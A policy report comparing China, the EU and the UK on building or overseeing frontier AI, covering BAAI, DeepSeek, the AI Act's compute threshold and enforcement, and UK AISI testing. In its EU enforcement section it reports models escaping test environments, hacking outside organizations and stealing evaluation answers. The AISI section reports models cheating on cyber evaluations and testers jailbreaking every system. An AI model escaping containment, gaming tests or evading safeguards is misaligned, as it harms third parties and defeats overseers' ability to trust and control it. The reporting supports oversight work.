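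Researchers who check AI companies may also need protection from the government that funds them. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that public computing programs need safeguards against political as well as corporate influence. In April 2025, NSF began canceling grants that the Trump administration judged too focused on diversity, including some for work on detecting deepfakes, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NAIRR provides computing time but no salaries, so a researcher who loses a grant may have nobody left to use that time.

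## China's state-backed laboratory and its private AI companies

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it would make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. American and British officials had published no plan to lead the world in AI by a fixed date. The Chinese state also owned some of the world's largest supercomputers and funded China's best universities. Of all governments, China's was probably the best placed to build a frontier model itself in these years.

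### The 2017 plan and the national champions

The plan had three stages, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by academics and policy analysts. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates.

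The State Council's view of who would do the work was fairly close to the White House's. Under a principle it called "Market-Dominant", companies would choose the technical approaches, while the government would plan, regulate and offer support. The council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The plan came out a month after Google's transformer paper. It listed eight areas of basic theory, including swarm intelligence and quantum computing, and eight key technologies, with natural language processing last. Officials also asked for work on unsupervised learning, AI supercomputing centers and systems that could support large-scale training. The plan therefore included most of the parts needed for a large language model, but it also included polar robots, smart courts and smart fisheries, and nobody had the task of combining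 the parts needed for a language model.

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech and language. In *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent*, Meng and Dai called the four companies the first "national champions". The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018 and had expanded the program to 15 platforms by August 2019.

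The champions received official backing and access to resources that only the state could open up, such as medical data, courts and city infrastructure. In return, they had to share software and data with smaller firms and report their progress every year. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) judged that similar platforms would probably have appeared without central planning. Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) pointed out that the companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The program was a way to spread AI through the economy, and none of the first five companies had the job of building a general-purpose model.

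### What Wu Dao 2.0 was

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit laboratory opened in November 2018, came much closer to a state attempt at the frontier. The science ministry and Beijing's city government and party committee sponsored it. It brought together scholars from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and leaders from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) considered BAAI China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at general AI. They saw it and two other state-sponsored laboratories, in Hangzhou and Shenzhen, as a shift from ordinary research grants to "big science". Besiroglu and colleagues called the money and computing power that such laboratories offered for training large models "unrivaled".

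In June 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* called it the largest language model in the world. Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor, led the team of more than 100 researchers.

Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of separate models, including one for Chinese and English text, one that matched images with text, and one, CogView, that generated images. Press reports described it as a single model that could do everything from writing text to predicting the shapes of proteins. No paper clearly described the version with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not properly assess it.

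The parameter count also meant less than it seemed to, because the team had used a design called mixture of experts. In a standard "dense" model like GPT-3, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters divided equally among 100 experts, and each token goes to two. Only 20 billion parameters are then used for that token. Under the usual rule of six operations per parameter, training takes 120 billion operations per token, about a ninth of the 1.05 trillion for GPT-3, even though the model has nearly six times as many parameters.

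Tang told the software company Zeta Alpha, in its *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), that the extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model did not guarantee better performance. Wu Dao's parameter count was better evidence of engineering skill than of performance. The only existing system that could train a mixture of experts on this scale depended on Google's chips and software, and Tang's team had written a replacement, FastMoE, that ran on ordinary graphics chips. Tang also believed that enlarging models was one of the simplest and most effective ways to improve them, which few leading academics in Britain would have said in 2021.

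BAAI's collaborative structure caused problems. In April 2022 readers found more than ten plagiarized sections in a 200-page review of large models that BAAI had organized with almost 100 co-authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to students, some of whom had as little as a week for a section. BAAI kept releasing models, including the open model Aquila in June 2023, but by then companies were moving ahead of it.

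### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five years after the government's plan, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed as a scramble, in which many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download.

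DeepSeek's research was funded by the profits of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade Chinese shares. By 2022 High-Flyer had collected about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and in 2023 Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund, set up DeepSeek as a separate company to pursue general AI. DeepSeek wasn't on the list of champions, and officials seem to have taken little notice of it until it succeeded. On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Liang attended a meeting with China's premier. A week later Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in US history.

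R1 was based on DeepSeek-V3, which is also a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and published a detailed account of the training. The company put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. The figures below for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come from the usual rule, counting only the parameters used on each token. The others come from Ding and Xiao or from published estimates.

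| Model | Date | Developer | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | BAAI | 1.75 trillion | not published |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | Alibaba | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²¹ |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
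| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Alibaba's M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used less than 2 percent as much compute. DeepSeek-V3 had well under half as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0 but was far better than any model BAAI released in 2021. Wu Dao's designers had therefore picked a good architecture, but models of that kind needed much more training.

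Alibaba was one of the original champions, but for smart cities. It worked with Tsinghua on part of the Wu Dao release, then built its own family of models, Qwen. By September 2025, Qwen was the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba also invested billions of dollars in at least five AI start-ups, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*.

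Two other leading companies have roots in the Wu Dao project. Tang and his team created Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, to develop applications for Wu Dao. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, co-wrote the paper on GLM, the training method behind Wu Dao's main language model.

As of December 4, 2025, companies had built all 25 of the highest-scoring open models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Five Chinese firms had built the 22 that scored above the best American model. Developers can tune their models to do well on such sites, so the ranking is only rough evidence of ability. State-owned firms and institutes also build models, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the government's register of approved models, found that most of these organizations were working on infrastructure and applications rather than competing at the frontier.

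### What the state still controls

A Chinese company can train a model without a license but needs approval before offering it to the public, so the state can keep off the domestic market a model that it could not have built itself. Regulators approved the first eight language models in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. MERICS, a German research institute, blamed the approval requirements for China's late start. By the time it wrote, regulators had approved 117 models.

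The government also influences which chips companies use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that Ding Xuexiang, a senior official, heads both the party's science commission and a semiconductor group that approves mergers and directs research money to "bottleneck technologies". In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

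The Chinese government's main tool for data centers is a national computing network, launched in 2022 to pool computing power much as an electrical grid pools electricity. According to CSIS, the network's target for 2025 was more than 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, with 60 percent in designated hubs. That was about one and a half times the speed of xAI's Colossus in March 2025, although the two figures may be based on different kinds of arithmetic.

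Control over staff is less formal. In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. China has published no general rule on such restrictions, so it is hard to know how many people they affect.

### The gap in computing power

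In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the AI supercomputing performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded, and China had about 15 percent. Their data omitted many machines, but other evidence also points to a large gap.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the buildings to work out how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. They used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside. Three buildings appeared to be running, with about 113,000 chips that together matched the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000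 to 141,000.

The Horinger site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If every chip worked on the same task at 40 percent of its maximum speed, Horinger could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, and Colossus 2 could do it in about 13 days. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

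Chinese factories cannot make up the difference soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is especially scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's whole usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

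Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) presents China's plentiful electricity as its strength in this competition. Cheap power lets a company use less efficient chips, but it still has to get enough of them.

Chinese companies have made up some of the shortfall by renting computing power from foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast now looks doubtful because, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), the US government and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' answers as training data. Parekh, a technology commentator, expects the American lead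 of three to six months to grow to nine.

### Why companies and not the state

China's AI policy looks much better if its aim was to build a strong national industry than if it was to pick the companies that would lead at the frontier. Officials chose national champions in speech recognition, medical imaging and smart cities, while DeepSeek, which later drew worldwide attention, began as a hedge fund's side project. But the 2017 plan had left technical choices to companies and had never promised a state-built frontier model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more computing power.

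BAAI's record is harder to excuse, because its leaders did want to build very large models. China's public sector also owned Sunway OceanLight, the largest known AI machine in the world in mid-2021. In theory it could have trained GPT-3 in less than two days at 40 percent of its maximum speed. In 2022 researchers from BAAI, Tsinghua, Alibaba and a state laboratory used a new Sunway supercomputer for a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters, again aiming for a record size. As in the United States, the state had a suitable machine but did not give one team most of the machine's time to train the best possible model.

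Chip controls are a poor explanation for these early years. The United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and some Chinese developers had cut their training short before then. In 2021 Alibaba planned to train a model called PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35, and Huawei's team stopped training its 200-billion-parameter PanGu model after 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Huawei was already under separate US sanctions, but Alibaba could still buy Nvidia's best chips. In October 2021 Inspur, a state-linked computer maker, trained a model with slightly more compute than GPT-3 had used, so training on this scale was possible in China for an organization that gave it priority.

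The controls matter much more for the period since 2023. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the shortage also pushed developers toward efficient designs such as mixture of experts. Private companies faced the same controls as BAAI, so the controls can explain how far Chinese models are behind American ones, but not why companies built the best Chinese models.

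There is stronger evidence that the state created the conditions for these companies, mainly by training people. Z.ai came directly out of a state-backed project, Moonshot's founder had worked on that project's methods, and DeepSeek hired largely from publicly funded Chinese universities. BAAI also released a large collection of cleaned Chinese text that others could use to train models. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but was not the only cause. Government support least explains DeepSeek's funding, which came from trading shares.

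The state may gain more power over China's AI companies if the latest American restrictions hold. Companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will depend more on Huawei, on data centers in the state's chosen hubs and on officials who decide which imports to allow. The state would still lack a laboratory that could replace these companies.

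## The European Union's AI law, drafted before general-purpose models

Like China, the European Union can keep AI models off its market, which gives it power over frontier labs, nearly all of them foreign. This power comes from the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021.

### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) divided specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. It proposed banning a few, such as social scoring by public authorities. Anyone selling AI for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, would have to control its risks, document how it worked and make sure people could supervise it. Chatbots would have to disclose to users that they were machines, and most other software would face no new duties.

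The draft law worked much like European product safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and the authorities judge it for that purpose. This suits a program that only ranks job applicants, but GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling since 2020, had no single purpose. If a small firm had built an applicant-ranking service on GPT-3, it would have been responsible for training data it had never seen, while OpenAI would have had no obligations for the model itself.

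The Commission defined AI broadly enough to include language models, and the European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentions a "single future-proof definition of AI". But the copy that the Council of the European Union sent to member governments for comment lists prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and market monitoring, with no rules for general-purpose models.

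The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI law did not anticipate general-purpose models. Negotiators added rules for them later, mostly after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) credits the law with anticipating these models, since drafting began before ChatGPT, but that is true only of the final law.

### The repair of 2022 and 2023

Member governments noticed the problem fairly early, but their first response was to exempt the developers. Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations in November 2021, drafted a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It would not have applied to a company merely for selling a general-purpose system. The duties would have fallen on whoever adapted the system to a regulated use.

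By December 2022 the governments had changed their minds and agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should also apply to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. They left the details to the Commission. ChatGPT had come out the week before, too late to influence the text much. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and voted for separate duties on the developers of "foundation models", including reducing foreseeable risks and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

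The rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. In December, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed on light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most capable.

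Every developer must now document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If a model may pose what the law calls systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

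The three governments got a code, but it supplements the legal duties instead of replacing them. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show how they comply. Those that sign the safety chapter promise to evaluate models before release, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty. Companies that don't sign must still meet the same legal duties in some other way.

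### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The negotiators chose training compute as the way to identify the most capable models. A developer has to treat its model as posing systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless it can persuade the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is just as capable, according to *Article 51*, its online guide to that part of the law.

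At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with *N* parameters takes 120*N*² operations, so 10²⁵ operations would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on about 5.8 trillion tokens. On H100 chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips, and costs around $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model above the Act's compute threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold.

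| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| Apertus | 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 |

DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, shows the threshold's main weakness, since training it took only a third of the compute that would have triggered the heavier duties. Efficient designs may keep even larger models below the threshold. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Next Web reported that developers ranked it above the leading American models in a blind comparison of coding. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used about 3.2 percent of its parameters on each token. If Moonshot kept that proportion and trained K3 on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just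 under the threshold. Moonshot may well have used more data, but outsiders can't tell without its figures.

The threshold also leaves out computing power that a model uses after training, although many current models become much better at hard problems when they can work on them for longer. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total covers all computing power used to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning and producing artificial training data. A developer that trains a small model on a stronger model's answers must therefore count the computing power used to produce those answers. The recital does not mention the far larger amount used to train the stronger model.

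The drafters knew that compute was only a proxy for what a model can do, and the recital calls it one of several relevant approximations. Developers know the figure roughly before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The Commission may change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it after considering the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024), which include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. But it has to notice such a model first, so it needs people who follow the field closely.

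### What the AI Office may demand

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, although for models already on the market by that date they have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies and depended on their cooperation. For months in 2026, the office sought access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos but had no power to require it.

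Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT came out. The AI Office can now require documents, obtain access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, about what Alphabet earned in 2025, the maximum would be $12 billion. Refusing a request for information is an offense in itself, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

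The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how model evaluations will work. The Commission may ask for a model's source code and parameters, for access to the machines that run it, and for permission to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It may ask for everything that the company's own employees can access. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, so that the company cannot learn which tests to prepare for. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

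On paper, the EU can see far more of a frontier model than a paying customer can, without having spent anything on training it.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change these powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published while the package was under negotiation, noted that the delay did not directly affect enforcement against general-purpose models. As a result, the EU is enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added late, before most of the high-risk rules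 from the Commission's original 2021 proposal.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office faced a difficult case almost immediately. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act, so his complaint may apply better to Parliament than to the AI Office.

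The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

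OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the material insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the office followed up by asking about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

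By the end of November the Commission had used its power to ask questions but had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a recall. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the office prefers to try dialogue first. Still, Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The law may not cover the incidents. It generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and lawyers told Constantin's outlet that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the break-outs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. Virkkunen arguably has the better case for models already on sale, because a developer must keep controlling their risks while it runs further tests, but the lawyers' argument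 is stronger for unreleased models.

This weakness also dates from 2021. When the negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, they kept product law's assumption that danger begins when a company sells something. That assumption suits cars, which harm few outsiders while they are still in the factory, but an AI model can break into another company's computers during testing.

### Staff, advisers and outside evaluators

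In June 2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web put the unit at 36 in July. The Commission then announced 38 more staff for the office (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). In late September, however, The New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit. The new staff may have joined other units or not started yet.

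With 40 people, the unit would have had little more than one person per model that Epoch AI had found above the threshold by mid-2025. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several parties warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Lawfare cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. The European Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI. The panel advises on how to classify and test models and can formally alert the office to a systemic risk.

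The Commission had planned to rely on these alerts during the year when it lacked enforcement powers, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). But it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, ten months into that year. After a special meeting on October 9, the panel's members contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

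The AI Office has turned to contractors for hands-on testing. In July 2025 it invited bids for six contracts worth about €9 million in total, five on particular risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and one on software for testing agents. That is less than it now costs to train one model at the threshold, though testing is much cheaper than training. Before August 2026, both the office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models.

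Evaluators who are both experienced and independent are hard to find. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who have tested frontier models did so under such contracts, because until recently they had no other way to get access. The regulation does not exclude them automatically, which is probably sensible, but the Commission will have to decide how much dependence on developers it can accept.

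### Legal power in place of the ability to build

The AI Act gives the EU a right to look inside OpenAI's models, which a European laboratory would not have had even with a leading model of its own. This right costs the EU a few hundred salaries and some contracts. Developers bear most of the cost, since they have to write the documents and provide the access. They also have good reason to comply, because they want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. Most of the large developers signed the Code of Practice a year before anyone could fine them.

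The penalties are a weaker threat than they appear. Withdrawing a leading model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, and President Trump has objected to earlier European fines on American technology firms. According to New York Times reporting summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible downsides if other countries did not follow. No authority can recall an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 from people who have already downloaded it.

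A shortage of expertise would weaken the law even if the Commission were willing to use every penalty. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups point out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare, including their own compute use and model scores. If a company reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, someone must be able to judge from its chips, electricity use and training time whether the figure is plausible.

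The same applies to the questions about escaped models. A company that has not searched its records thoroughly can truthfully say it knows of no further cases. Someone who has run such tests would also ask how the company searched, which systems kept logs and what its monitors would have missed. Full access does not help much either if the testers are poor at elicitation.

These objections concern staffing rather than ownership of a frontier lab. The EU could hire several hundred specialists for a small fraction of what a training program costs. But it would have to compete with the labs' salaries and find people who have worked with the largest models, few of whom live in Europe.

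The AI Office is now considering whether to place outsiders in the companies for long periods. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, asks experts how "embedded" evaluators with employee-like access should work, what qualifications they need, whether a regulator should grade them, and when a company may censor their reports. The workshop is due in January 2027.

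## The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models the state did not build

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the leading American companies' models with their agreement, often before release. Britain hired qualified staff first and has not given them legal powers comparable to those of the EU's AI Office, which is still looking for people who can use its powers.

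### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The British government announced AISI's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, and gave it £100 million to start. Ministers placed it inside their own department instead of giving the job to the Alan Turing Institute, and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In September 2023 its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee that the taskforce's main aim was "state capacity".

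When Hogarth arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had left a PhD to advise the secretary of state. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's team had 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. This was only a start, since ten people with five years each would reach that total. Hogarth wanted the team because the companies were assessing the safety of their own models. He thought OpenAI had made an earnest effort with GPT-4, but said the state could not go on relying on companies "marking their own homework".

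The taskforce's advisory board combined AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, with the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. Hogarth reasoned that the state already employed experts on cyberattacks and biological attacks, who could tell the AI researchers what to look for. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience and said he would announce more members. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 it moved the institute further toward security, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in the name and saying the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

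Between October 2023 and February 2024, AISI took on 23 researchers and began testing models before release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests. AISI says it now has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI.

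The AI Security Institute's budget is nearly eight times the yearly value of the Turing Institute's founding grant, but somewhat less than the cost of training GPT-4. Its priority access to public computers such as Isambard-AI helps with its own research and with testing open-weight models, but much less with testing closed models, which stay on their developers' servers.

### How a test works

AISI has published more about its cyber tests than about its other tests. To design them, staff first choose a risk, then work out how an attacker would proceed and which steps an AI model might make easier. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how this risk modeling led the institute to build more realistic tasks.

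The institute's early cyber tests adapted public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These are easy to score, but each tests a single skill, and Ghanem points out that they are simple, unrealistic and do a poor job of representing how defenders monitor their systems. A real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

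The next step is elicitation, in which testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands and read the results, tell it what to attack, and limit how many tokens it may use. For some tests they also need the developer to switch off the model's safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model could attack a network if it refuses to try, and criminals may find a way past the refusal.

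The testers then run the same task several times, because a model does not take the same steps on every attempt. On a range, they record how many steps the model completed and whether it reached the end. They also need to read the transcripts, because an automatic scorer may credit a model with a skill it has not shown if, for example, it found the answer through a mistake in the test's design. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

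Finally, AISI tells the developer what it found so that the company can fix faults before release. It also briefs officials in Britain and allied countries and publishes some results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, uses the cyber findings in its advice to businesses.

### The trends report of December 2025

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it rose from below 5 percent to more than 40 percent. Models also beat researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

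Safeguards had improved too. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. They needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs may already be a less useful measure.

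The government stressed that these were controlled tests and that the report was neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. That caution was fair, but the report gave ministers measured trends on the most advanced models, including closed ones, which no British public body could have done in 2020.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a clear improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

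Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

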